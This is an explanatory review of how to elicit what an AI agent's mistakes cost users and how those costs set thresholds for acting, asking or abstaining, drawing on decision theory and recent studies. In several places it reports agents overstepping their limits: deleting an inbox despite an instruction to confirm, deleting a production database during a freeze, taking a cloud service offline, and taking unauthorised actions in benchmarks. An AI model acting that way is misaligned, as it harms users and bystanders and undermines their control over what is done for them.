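# Eliciting the costs of agent mistakes from the people they act for

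## What counts as the cost of an agent's mistake?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on a person's behalf, such as by sending email or deleting files. Many times in a session, it must decide whether to act, ask first or do nothing. The sensible choice depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how much a wrong action would cost the person. Developers can estimate the likelihood by running tests, but the cost is harder to estimate because it depends on the person's circumstances. Elicitation means finding out such information by asking people, offering them choices or observing what they approve.

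In a simple example of the problem from February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had connected her email to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program, and told it to ask for confirmation before acting. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, an article in the magazine Fortune, reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox anyway and that Yue had to run to the computer hosting it. The same set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, a follow-up in the same magazine, attributed the failure to the real inbox being too large for the prompt that had worked in the trial. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) identifies the mechanism as context compaction. A language model can take in only so much text at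 once, so in a long session the software around it condenses the earlier part, and Yue's instruction was lost in the process. That entry also describes the damage more cautiously, using the phrase "attempted to delete", whereas Fortune reported that the whole inbox was deleted.

Yue's instruction was clear, but the system lost it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found the same fault in 28 of the 290 public reports of file misuse they collected. Most users never give such an instruction. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, start from the premise that users rarely list which actions are off-limits, though they did not measure how rarely. They gave coding agents harmless tasks in two versions, identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user consented to. The agent Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope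 actions on the paired scenarios was 17.1% without that text and zero with it.

An agent with no boundary to read has to infer one, and for that it needs some idea of what each mistake would cost.

### The basic quantities

The *user* is the person an agent acts for, who bears the cost of its mistakes (in legal terms, the principal). The *error cost*, C, is what a wrong action of a given kind would cost a given user, in money or any other common unit. The *asking cost*, k, is what the interruption and the effort of answering cost her. *Abstention* means asking the user or leaving the action undone, instead of the agent acting on its own judgement. Asking takes the user's attention, and an undone task is left for her to deal with.

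The *cost ratio*, C/k, is the error cost divided by the asking cost. An agent acts without asking when its probability of being right is above its *threshold*, and in the simplest case the cost ratio is the only cost information it needs to set that threshold.

### Wrong outputs and unauthorised actions

If a chatbot gives the wrong time for a meeting, the user can check it, and she loses very little until she relies on it. An agent that cancels the meeting by mistake has already changed something in the world. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of failures drawn from 695 documented incidents, compares two cases. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot spent much of a two-hour conversation declaring its love for a journalist, who could have closed the window at any point. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database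 during a freeze on changes, and he learned of it after it was done.

An agent can also do competent work that nobody authorized. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent returns a sound list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. She loses nothing she wanted, but the agent has made a decision she had kept for herself. The paper's benchmark therefore scores task completion separately from overstepping. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user didn't authorize. Agents took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models, and in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, so completing the task was no sign that the agent had stayed within its authorization.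 These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the tasks were developed from 44 known cases of overstepping and each puts the agent under some pressure to overstep.

That study included 91 pairs of tasks whose two versions differed in whether the out-of-scope action did direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it did harm and in 20.8% when it did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a reliable difference. Agents that properly weighed the cost of a mistake should have held back far more often in the harmful versions.

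Whether an action counts as a mistake also depends on whose standard is used. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, yet 30 of the 34 people who had to approve or refuse every action individually allowed it. Users can also object to actions that the task does cover. For example, a user who has requested a ride to the airport may still want the agent to ask before it pays.

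The user's own verdict is the better standard for estimating the cost of mistakes. An action is a mistake if the user would not have authorised it knowing what it would do. This covers both the uninvited deletion and the botched errand. A participant in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) described an agent that kept picking the wrong dates when booking flights. The participant had authorised it to book a flight, but not on those dates. The deleted promotions also count as a mistake, though a minor one whose cost is mostly lost trust and whatever regret people feel over an action nobody asked them about.

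### What goes into an error cost

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy of the effects of actions on a phone, refined in workshops with 12 specialists. It covers most of the costs a mistake can have, including changes to the user's money, labour and possessions, and effects on other people and on how they see the user. It also distinguishes several degrees of reversibility.

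The easiest cost to see is money lost to an unwanted purchase, a payment to the wrong account, or a refund the user did not owe. Repair time is often the larger cost, and its value depends on what the user's time is worth. Among the file incidents whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could establish, 31% were easy to fix, 29% took the user substantial effort, such as restoring from backups, and 40% were partly or wholly unrecoverable. People seldom post publicly about a deletion they quickly reversed, so permanent losses probably make up a much smaller share of all such mistakes.

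An agent's mistake can also embarrass the user. An ill-judged message can lower a colleague's or client's opinion of them, and an apology may not restore it. An estimate that counts only money spent and hours lost will miss this harm.

Some of the harm falls on other people. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that apparently removed a stranger from a waiting list. Wang and colleagues recount how Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent. C includes such harm only as far as the user cares about it or has to answer for it. Questioning the agent's user would not fully reveal the harm to the stranger who lost a place at the gym. Costs learned from users will therefore be too low, from anyone else's point of view,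 for actions that mainly affect outsiders.

The cost of a mistake can also include lost options, which are things the user could do before the action but not after it. An order is easy to cancel until it ships. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message, but only for a couple of minutes. A leaked password cannot be made secret again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects the user cannot undo with the time and money she is willing to spend. Irreversibility therefore depends partly on how much she is willing to spend, since with unlimited time and money a person could rebuild a good deal of what agents destroy.

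Simply adding these parts together would overstate the error cost. A user who loses a document can rewrite it or do without it, and a sensible user chooses whichever is less bad for her, so the error cost should include only one of the two. The total also depends on when she notices the loss. In most of the file incidents, the user noticed the damage at once, but in about one in ten the user noticed it only later, when repair tends to be harder.

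### Why the cost belongs to an action and a user together

Suppose an agent sends the message "I can start on the first of June" to the wrong address. A student looking for summer work writes a short apology and forgets about it. An employee may lose her current job if the message reaches her manager. The email is the same in both cases, so an agent that knew only the action could not tell how serious the mistake was.

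The cost of a mistake depends on the user's circumstances as much as her temperament. Qu and colleagues describe a request to tidy a directory of five files, one of them an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of a company's production credentials. An agent that deletes the backup along with the rubbish completes the task but causes a serious loss. If the user had kept a second copy elsewhere, the same deletion would have been harmless. In Yue's case, Ahmed tried to put the incident in proportion by remarking that her inbox "may only be of supreme importance to her". But an agent working on her behalf should learn how much the inbox matters to her, rather than to other people.

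There is some evidence of how much people differ in what they will let an agent do. When the assistant in Yan's simulation proposed to delete an old work timesheet permanently, 12 of the 34 people deciding on every action agreed and 22 refused. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, in which 203 people in the United States set permissions for an imagined personal assistant. Few requests got the same answer from everyone, and people would share a kind of data, such as their location, with one app but not another. These answers are only indirect evidence about costs, since a refusal alone doesn't show whether the person thinks a mistake would do serious harm or strongly suspects that the agent has got it wrong.

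Even so, variation this large is a reason not to use the same costs for everyone. Michael and Roesner (2026) make a similar argument about security rules in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, noting that many recent proposals apply one policy to all users of a product, although different users need different things. A developer could reasonably ship default costs for a new user, but the defaults would need correcting as soon as the agent learned anything about her.

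### A freelancer and her assistant

Suppose a freelance designer has an assistant that handles her email, invoices and project files. The assistant can make many kinds of mistakes, and this example uses three. Each question it asks her costs her $0.50.

| Wrong action | Error cost (C) | Cost ratio (C/k) |
|---|---|---|
| Misfiling an email | $2 | 4 |
| Sending an invoice to the wrong client | $50 | 100 |
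| Deleting the only copy of a project folder | $5,000 | 10,000 |

The $2 covers a few minutes of searching at worst. The $50 covers a correction, an apology and a client now knowing what she charges somebody else. The $5,000 is mostly for weeks of rebuilding. Each figure is an average for one kind of mistake, and individual mistakes can differ widely from it. If ninety-nine misfiled emails cost her $1 each and the hundredth contains a deadline and costs her $101, the average is still $2.

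The asking cost is the only number with a rough basis in data. Participants in Yan's study who decided on all 18 actions took 142 seconds on average, or just under eight seconds a decision. At $60 an hour, each decision costs about 13 cents. But those participants were already at the screen with nothing else to do, while the freelancer has to interrupt her work and then get back into it. An asking cost of fifty cents covers thirty seconds of her time at the same rate.

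All the dollar figures in the example, including the hourly rate, are invented. Real ones could come from broadly two sources. A *stated cost* comes from what a person says, including what she says about imagined cases. A *revealed cost* comes from what she does when the consequences are real or seem real to her. The two can differ, as when the freelancer says that losing the folder would cost her $5,000 but has never spent an afternoon setting up a backup.

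## How do the costs decide whether an agent should act, ask or hold back?

An agent that is about to act can compare the average cost of going ahead with the cost of asking. Let p be the probability that the action is right. The agent is then wrong with probability 1 − p, and a wrong action costs the user C, so going ahead costs her (1 − p)C on average. Asking costs her k whatever she answers. Going ahead is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than k, which rearranges to a threshold on p:

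p > 1 − k/C

With the freelance designer's costs, the threshold is 1 − 0.50/2, or 0.75, for filing an email, 0.99 for sending an invoice and 0.9999 for deleting a project folder. Suppose her assistant is 97% sure that each action is right. Filing the email would lose her six cents on average, less than the 50 cents a question costs, so the assistant should go ahead. Sending the invoice would lose her $1.50 on average and deleting the folder $150, so it shouldn't do either without asking.

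The fraction k/C is the largest chance of error she should accept without the agent asking her first: one in 4 for the email, one in 100 for the invoice and one in 10,000 for the folder. Doubling both costs leaves the fraction unchanged. If a mistake costs less than a question, the fraction is greater than one and the agent should never ask.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) that this is the only threshold that minimises the average cost, provided the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the actions it rates at 90% are right. But the user may care about more than the average. Under this rule, a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $5,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 50 cents. If the freelancer would pay several dollars to avoid that chance, her C should be higher than the price of rebuilding the folder.

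The threshold also depends on what C includes. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, state the rule for voice assistants with a separate term, G, for the benefit of a correct action. Acting is then worth pG − (1 − p)C on average and asking is worth G − k, so the agent should act rather than ask when p is above 1 − k/(G + C). This threshold is higher than the earlier one because a wrong action does damage and also leaves the user without what she wanted. The two formulas agree if C in the earlier one already counts the lost benefit.

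For a voice assistant, p is the probability that it heard the words correctly, that the speaker was talking to it, and that the speaker had the authority to make the request. If each condition holds with probability 0.97, independently of the others, p is only 0.91, which is enough for filing the freelancer's email but not for sending her invoice. Latif and colleagues tested an explicit decision step that weighed evidence about these conditions along with the risk of the action. On recorded audio, it cut the share of side talk that the assistant acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%. The assistant still served 83–85% of valid requests, assuming that its clarifying questions succeeded.

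### Leaving the action undone

An agent can also do nothing. Let m be what the user loses when the agent doesn't take a correct action. She loses nothing if the action would have been wrong, so her average loss from doing nothing is pm. Doing nothing is better than asking when p is below k/m, and better than acting when p is below C/(C + m). The values of m in this table are invented.

| Action | Error cost (C) | Cost of leaving it undone (m) | What the assistant should do |
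|---|---|---|---|
| File an email | $2 | $1 | Leave it below 0.5, ask from 0.5 to 0.75, act above 0.75 |
| Send an invoice | $50 | $20 | Leave it below 0.025, ask from 0.025 to 0.99, act above 0.99 |
| Delete a project folder | $5,000 | $0.30 | Leave it below 0.99994, act above that, never ask |

Deleting the folder would save the freelancer 30 cents of storage, which is worth less than the time she would spend answering a question about it. The assistant should therefore leave the folder alone without asking, unless it is almost certain that she would want it deleted. Many actions that nobody requested are probably also worth too little to the user to justify a question.

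*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey, adds another option, which is to prepare a suggestion or draft that the user can reject. An assistant that writes the freelancer's invoice and leaves it among the drafts has done most of the work, and a mistake does her little harm as long as she reads the draft before sending it. The survey also holds that an agent that doesn't know whether it has authorization may ask for it but may not act, even if the arithmetic favors acting.

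### From reading characters to sharing a calendar

The rule is older than AI agents. Engineers first needed it for machines that read printed characters, which could either name a character or leave it for someone else to decide. VisionBib's computer vision bibliography, *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, credits a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow with introducing this second option, called rejection, to classification. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting and showed how a system's error rate follows from its rejections.

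Modern notation for Chow's rule sets the cost of an error to 1. If a rejection costs c, the machine should name the most likely character only when its probability exceeds 1 − c. Dividing both of the freelancer's costs by C gives c = k/C and therefore the same threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine doesn't need to know the exact probability. If c is 0.2, it only needs to know whether the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps an agent whose probabilities are rough, as long as they are not close to the threshold.

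The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds an upper limit on the cost of rejection. With two possible answers, a random guess is wrong half the time, so a rejection that costs more than half as much as an error is never worth it. If the freelancer's assistant is choosing between two folders for an email, and a misfiled email costs her $2, it should never ask a question that costs her more than $1.

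In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied this reasoning to software that shares the initiative with its user. His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. LookOut used the text of an open email to estimate how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask her whether she wanted one, or wait.

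Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the software does and what the user wants. Each option's average value forms a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, and the software should choose the option whose line is highest at the current probability. Typically, the lines cross at two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and one between asking and acting, as in the first two rows of the table.

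Horvitz also noted that the values change with the user's situation. An unwanted appointment window is a bigger nuisance when she is deep in other work, so the threshold for acting should rise. If she is in a hurry, failing to help is worse for her, so the threshold should fall. An agent can also make its questions less disruptive by waiting for a better moment. When Horvitz recorded how long several users read a message before opening the calendar, he found that they wanted more time with longer messages.

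### When the user's answer is unreliable

The basic rule assumes that asking always prevents the mistake. But users mishear questions and answer vaguely, as Latif and colleagues observe, and a user in a hurry may approve something she has not read. Suppose that she catches a wrong action only with probability r. Asking then costs k plus the average cost of the mistakes she misses, (1 − r)(1 − p)C. Going ahead still costs (1 − p)C. The difference between them is the loss that her answer prevents, r(1 − p)C, and asking is worthwhile only if this exceeds k. The threshold becomes:

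p > 1 − k/(rC)

If the freelancer catches only half of the misdirected invoices when asked, her threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.98. The agent should ask her less often because a question that prevents only half the mistakes is worth half as much and costs her the same. She is still worse off than an attentive user, since at p = 0.95 asking costs her $0.50 plus an expected $1.25 for the mistakes she misses.

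When a mistake would be very costly, an unreliable answer from the user is usually a reason for the agent to hold back. If the assistant is 90% sure about the folder and she would catch half of its mistakes when asked, going ahead costs her $500 on average, asking costs about $250, and leaving the folder where it is costs less than 30 cents.

In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that when an agent relies on stored information, its best choice can move from going ahead to checking, and then to declining without a check, as the cost of an error rises and its belief stays the same. In their example, an agent saved a delivery address sixty days ago, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. It might use the address unchecked for routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

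As an invented example, suppose the address is right with probability 0.72, a check costs $1 and gives the correct result nine times in ten, and not shipping costs $10. Under their model, the agent should ship if a wrong delivery would cost less than about $17, check first if it would cost between $17 and about $206, and not ship if it would cost more. Above $206, the check isn't worth paying for because an address it confirms still has a 4% chance of being wrong. A perfect check would remove this upper limit if it were cheap enough.

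### When a question gathers information

The user's answer can change which action the agent proposes, not just whether it goes ahead. Suppose the freelancer's assistant thinks an invoice belongs to Adler with probability 60%, to Baker with 30% and to Cole with 10%. If it sends the invoice to Adler at once, it has a 40% chance of losing $50, an average loss of $20. If it first asks, "Is this for Adler?", a yes removes the risk, and a no leaves Baker as the best guess, with a 25% chance of error. The average loss falls to $5, so the question is worth $15. "Is this for Cole?" is worth only $5, because the likely answer is no and the assistant would still have to guess between the other two.

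This is the value of information, an idea from the decision theory of the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turn it into a rule for language-model agents in *Value of Information*. For each question, the agent calculates how well its best action would do on average after hearing the answer, and subtracts how well its best action would do now. It asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking, then repeats the calculation. When no question is worth its cost, it acts. A question that cannot change the action is worth nothing, however much it would tell the agent about the user. If the answer would remove all uncertainty about the right action, the question is worth (1 − p)C, which gives the basic threshold again. "Which client is this for?" is such a question, and it is worth the full $20.

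In their method, the language model estimates the probability of each possible intention, predicts how the user would answer each candidate question, and updates those probabilities after each imagined answer.

The main test was a version of 20 Questions with two levels of stakes. The agent had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point, or diagnose one of 15 medical conditions for 10 points, and lost a fraction of a point for each question. The scores match a bundle of ten animal games and one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 points per question, the method scored 14.14. An agent that kept asking until its confidence reached a fixed level scored 11.49 at best, but one with a fixed allowance of up to 20 questions scored 14.40, slightly more than the method. The method's advantage was clearer at 0.05 points per question, where it scored 9.07 and the best fixed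 number of questions scored 8.30.

One pair of games shows how the stakes affected when the value-of-information agent stopped asking questions. In the diagnosis game, the agent with a fixed confidence level stopped after nine questions, 90% sure of a wrong answer, while the value-of-information agent asked thirteen and got it right. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, though it was only 55% confident. The fixed-confidence agent needed nine more questions to reach 90% confidence in the same animal.

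With a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results depended on how many points were deducted per question. At deductions of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the method beat the best tuned alternative by up to 1.36 points. At 0.10, it scored 0.90 points lower than that alternative. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero. An agent with accurate beliefs would not keep asking questions that lose it points on average, so the model probably overestimated how informative the answers would be. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals.

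The other tests were choosing flights for a user with hidden preferences and shopping from instructions with details removed. With GPT-4.1 and a charge of 0.01, the method did slightly better than the best alternative on flights (0.35 against 0.32) and tied with it on shopping.

### When to ask during a long task

Many agent tasks take several steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.9 will get the whole task right only about 35% of the time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of when to ask as a scheduling problem. Checking every step wastes the user's time, but a user who checks only at the end may have to search a long record for the error and wait while the agent redoes the work.

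Their model estimates how long each possible schedule of checks would take. Each check takes time, and if it reveals an error, the user steps through the actions since the last check until she finds the first wrong one and corrects it. The agent then repeats the work from there. The model works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

Forty-eight people tried the schedules with a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them. The saving came almost entirely from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% more. The average somewhat overstates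 the benefit, because the agent made an error in every run compared. At the accuracies the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had no error, and the extra checks save no time in those runs.

Time is the only cost in this model. The cost of an error is the time it takes to find it and redo the work, which makes sense for an item in a shopping cart but not for a payment or a deleted file. Some participants noticed this gap. One wanted frequent checks for "something elaborate like trip planning" and a single check at the end for groceries, but the model used only error rates and times to schedule checks, and the agent often got groceries wrong. Zhou and colleagues leave money and irreversible harm to future work, and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is.

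The user may also have several agents running at once, all with questions for her. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this case. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search old records for it, ask the user, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. The user is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. The model divides the cost of asking into the interruption, the effort of answering and the delay while the task waits.

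For an agent with nothing else to do, the best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. In one example, where each period of delay costs 1 unit, the agent should ask at once if interrupting the person costs 1.5 units or less, but only after three failed searches if it costs 8. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, because it can work while it waits for the answer.

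When several agents share a user, each question also delays the others. Suppose the user is available half the time, and two stalled tasks lose 4 units and 1 unit per period. Answering the urgent question first makes the other task wait two extra periods on average, which adds a loss of 2 units. Wang, Liu and Wang estimate this cost for every pair of tasks and use it to decide which agents ask and in what order. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, their policy came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Its cost was 18–31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. In a smaller trial with language-model agents making purchasing decisions, its cost was 11.2% lower than that of a policy that ignored the competition for attention, but only when the user had limited availability and search costs were high. When she was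 always available and search costs were high, the two policies had the same cost.

So k depends on how busy the user is and what else is waiting. If a queue of questions doubled the freelancer's asking cost to $1, the basic rule would lower her threshold for invoices from 0.99 to 0.98, and the assistant would take more chances. This model can't show whether it should, because its agents never act on a guess and so there is no error cost.

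### Where the models get their error costs

None of the models that weigh an error cost explains how to find out how bad a mistake would be for a particular person. Dong and colleagues chose to value a diagnosis ten times as highly as an animal. Wang, Wang and colleagues fitted most of their losses to training data from a simulated environment. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objected that classification methods that weigh error costs have a similar problem, because those costs are usually unknown in practice.

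LookOut came closest to asking users about costs. It started from default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. As Horvitz pointed out, a threshold set this way still implies a judgement about costs. Under the basic rule, a user who sets hers at 0.95 is in effect treating a mistake as twenty times as bad as a question, even if she has never thought about the cost of a mistake.

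## How can people be asked directly what a mistake would cost them?

The freelance designer knows things about her clients and files that no developer could guess, so an obvious way to learn what a mistake would cost her is to ask her. The question can be about money, risk or how bad she would feel. Each type of question requires a different calculation, and one person's answers to different types may be inconsistent.

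### Asking for a price

One direct question to ask a user is "What is the most you would pay to stop this invoice going to the wrong client?" Economists call her answer her *willingness to pay*, and it directly estimates C, the cost of the mistake. Asking what she would pay to avoid an interruption gives k, the cost of interrupting her, in the same way.

The developer could instead ask the freelancer how much compensation would make her indifferent to the mistake (her *willingness to accept* it). People usually name a higher figure for this, partly because their income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. If she would pay $50 to avoid the mistake but want $200 to accept it, her threshold is 0.99 using the first figure and 0.9975 using the second. An assistant that is 99.5% sure would send the invoice under the first threshold and ask her under the second.

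Willingness to accept fits the situation better, since the user already has the client's goodwill and would be losing it. But she loses nothing by naming a high figure, so she may exaggerate. The developer should use the same form of question for the mistake and the interruption, because mixing them would distort the ratio. Differences in wealth distort it less, since a richer user will probably name higher prices for both.

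Dividing the amount someone would pay to remove a risk of the mistake by the probability of the mistake gives its cost, C. If someone would pay 50 cents to remove a 1-in-100 chance, C is $0.50 / 0.01, or $50. But people often give much the same answer when the chance is ten times smaller. If that person would also pay 50 cents to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance, C comes out at $500 for the same mistake.

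### Office workers who priced interruptions

Eric Horvitz, who built the calendar assistant LookOut, spent several years with colleagues at Microsoft estimating the cost of interruptions, a large part of k, by asking users about money. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) describe asking users what they would pay to avoid each kind of disruption, such as a phone call or a silent on-screen alert, in each of several states, such as concentrating alone or talking in the office. Software then estimated the probability of each state from the user's calendar and computer activity, a camera and a microphone, multiplied it by the price for that state, and added up the results.

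*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) gives a simple example in which a user puts the cost of an interruption at $1 when she is busy and nothing when she is free. If the software estimates a 0.7 probability that she is busy, the expected cost of interrupting her is 70 cents. A cost of zero does no harm when the software is only deciding whether to display a message. In an agent, it would raise the threshold for acting without asking to 1, so the agent would ask about everything whenever the user was free.

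Horvitz and Apacible report that users were "comfortable" naming prices, but this does not show that the prices were right. They tested whether the software could predict the cost level (low, medium or high) that a person had assigned to each moment of a recorded working session. For two people with about five hours of recordings each, it was correct 73% and 64% of the time, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing that person's most common level. When the researchers applied each person's model to the other, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%. A survey by Rosenthal and colleagues, summarised in *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), also found that the cost of an interruption varies from person to person.

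Another prototype, *Bayesphone* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2005), had users state what they would pay to avoid a ringing phone and, for each group of callers, what it would cost them to have a call go to voicemail. Before a meeting, the phone could ask the user whether she planned to attend, but only if the answer was likely to save her more than being asked would cost her. Two members of the team used the prototype for four months.

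The researchers made the pricing easier as they tried to reach more people. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes a system in which users moved sliders to adjust preset interruption costs. This is less work than pricing interruptions from scratch, though people tend to stay close to the starting value they see. BusyBody's users found it easier to choose between two levels than three.

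Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues stopped asking for dollar amounts in a call-routing system offered across the company. In *Experiences with the Design, Fielding, and Evaluation of a Real-Time Communications Agent*, they had users rate callers as low, medium or high priority and rate the interruption cost of situations on the same scale. A call went through if its priority was at least as high as the current cost. At the time of the study, 157 employees were using this feature, and most of those surveyed said that each of the two main set-up tasks had taken them 5 to 15 minutes. Their strongest request, which scored 4.51 out of 5, was for clear summaries of what would happen when different people called. Users of agents may well want such summaries too. The freelancer could judge a figure of $50 better if she saw which invoices the assistant would then send without asking.

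### Gambles and tolerated mistakes

A *standard gamble* measures preferences without using money, by offering a choice between a certain outcome and a risky one. In medicine, the certain outcome might be living with an illness, and the risky one might be a treatment that either cures the patient or kills her. The interviewer varies the odds until the patient has no preference between the two.

The freelancer could be offered a choice between answering one question, which is the certain outcome, and a gamble in which the assistant sends the invoice without asking and it goes to the wrong client with probability q. If she has no preference at q = 0.01, then k = 0.01C and the cost ratio is 1/q, or 100. Her choices also reflect her attitude to risk, which a threshold based on average costs leaves out. But finding the q at which she has no preference takes several choices for each kind of mistake.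 *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) describes standard gambles as slow, hard to think about and prone to producing biased estimates.

A *tolerance question* looks for the same balance point in one step: "Out of 100 invoices sent without asking you, how many could go to the wrong client before you would rather be asked every time?" Suppose she answers n. A hundred questions would cost her 100k, and n mistakes would cost her nC. If these are equal, then:

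C/k = 100/n

An answer of 5 implies a ratio of 20 and a threshold of 0.95. The user doesn't have to put a price on anything, and the answer is already in the form the agent needs. But her answer depends on how she imagines the questions. If she pictures answering them on a quiet afternoon, the ratio will be too high for a day when she is busy.

The bigger weakness is that the estimate is unreliable when answers are low, as they are for costly mistakes. Answering 1 instead of 2 doubles the estimated ratio from 50 to 100, while answering 20 instead of 21 hardly changes it. People distinguish small probabilities poorly, so the choice between 1 and 2 may reflect little more than a liking for round numbers. An answer of zero implies an infinite ratio, and an agent that took it literally would never act without asking. For the project folder, the answer that matches her costs is one mistake in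 10,000, which she cannot express out of 100. A larger base would allow that answer, but few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

The question can also be reversed by asking the person, "How many questions would you answer to prevent one misdirected invoice?" Her answer is the cost ratio itself, so saying 101 instead of 100 changes it by only 1%. She may still be wrong by a factor of two or more, because she has probably never had to make that trade.

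### Rating how bad a mistake would be

Rating scales are the easiest to use. The freelancer could rate each mistake from 0 (harmless) to 100 (the worst she can imagine) in a few seconds. Tsalatsanis and colleagues note that people understand such scales well, but a single scale can't capture trade-offs. If she rates a misfiled email 5 and a deleted folder 95, the ratings rank the two mistakes but don't measure how much worse one is than the other. The folder's rating is nineteen times as high, but by her dollar figures losing it is 2,500 times as bad.

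In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had twenty computer science students complete five tasks with an agent, OpenClaw, and rate each on scales from 1 to 5. When the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, the students' wish to be asked first averaged 4.65, and their trust averaged 3.10, the lowest trust rating of the five tasks. Because 4.65 is so near the top of the scale, a more worrying action could hardly have scored higher. The email also went out from a test account, so the students had nothing to lose. They showed less concern about a task with higher stakes, checking an assignment before submission, but there the agent only had to find the right file and look for missing material.

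People's answers also depend on how the mistake is described. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied 73 experienced users and found that many kinds of failure did not occur to participants until they read a concrete scenario. A developer who asks "What are you worried about?" will therefore get an incomplete list. Participants also thought that the failures they rated most severe were the hardest to notice, so their severity ratings may already include the danger of finding out late. If so, adding a separate allowance for late discovery would count that danger twice.

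### Two ratings of regret

Tsalatsanis and colleagues designed a method for doctors that is about as easy to answer as a rating scale but uses two scales, so that the answers form a trade-off. A doctor first rates how much she would regret failing to give a treatment the patient needed, from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most she could feel). She then rates, on the same scale, how much she would regret giving a treatment the patient did not need.

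In their example, the doctor answers 60 and 30. If the patient has the disease with probability p, withholding treatment brings an average regret of 60p, and treating brings 30(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 30/(60 + 30), or 33%, so she should treat if p is higher than that.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's actions. Suppose the freelancer rates her regret at 60 if the assistant sends a wrong invoice and at 30 if it fails to send a correct one. The assistant should then prefer sending the invoice to leaving it unsent when the probability that the invoice is correct is above 60/(60 + 30), or 67%. This is the threshold C/(C + m), with regret in place of dollars.

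When the choice is between acting and asking, the second rating has to be about a needless question. Suppose she gives 80 to a wrong invoice sent without asking and 4 to an interruption over an invoice that was right. The confidence threshold for acting is then 80/84, or about 0.95. The cost ratio is 21, one more than the ratio of the ratings, because regret is measured against the best choice in hindsight, and preventing the wrong invoice would still have meant interrupting her with a question.

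Each regret rating can cover money, time and embarrassment together. Tsalatsanis and colleagues consider this an advantage, because most treatments have several good and bad effects that are hard to trade off one by one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model for scheduling an agent's questions could also combine time, money, emotional costs and risks. A regret rating is one way to put these in a common unit.

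But the method assumes that a rating of 60 means twice as much regret as a rating of 30. Whole-number ratings up to 100 also can't produce a cost ratio above 101, so they can't represent the project folder's ratio of 10,000. Near that limit, changing the rating for a needless question from 1 to 2 nearly halves the ratio. The tolerance question is similarly sensitive to small changes in the answer.

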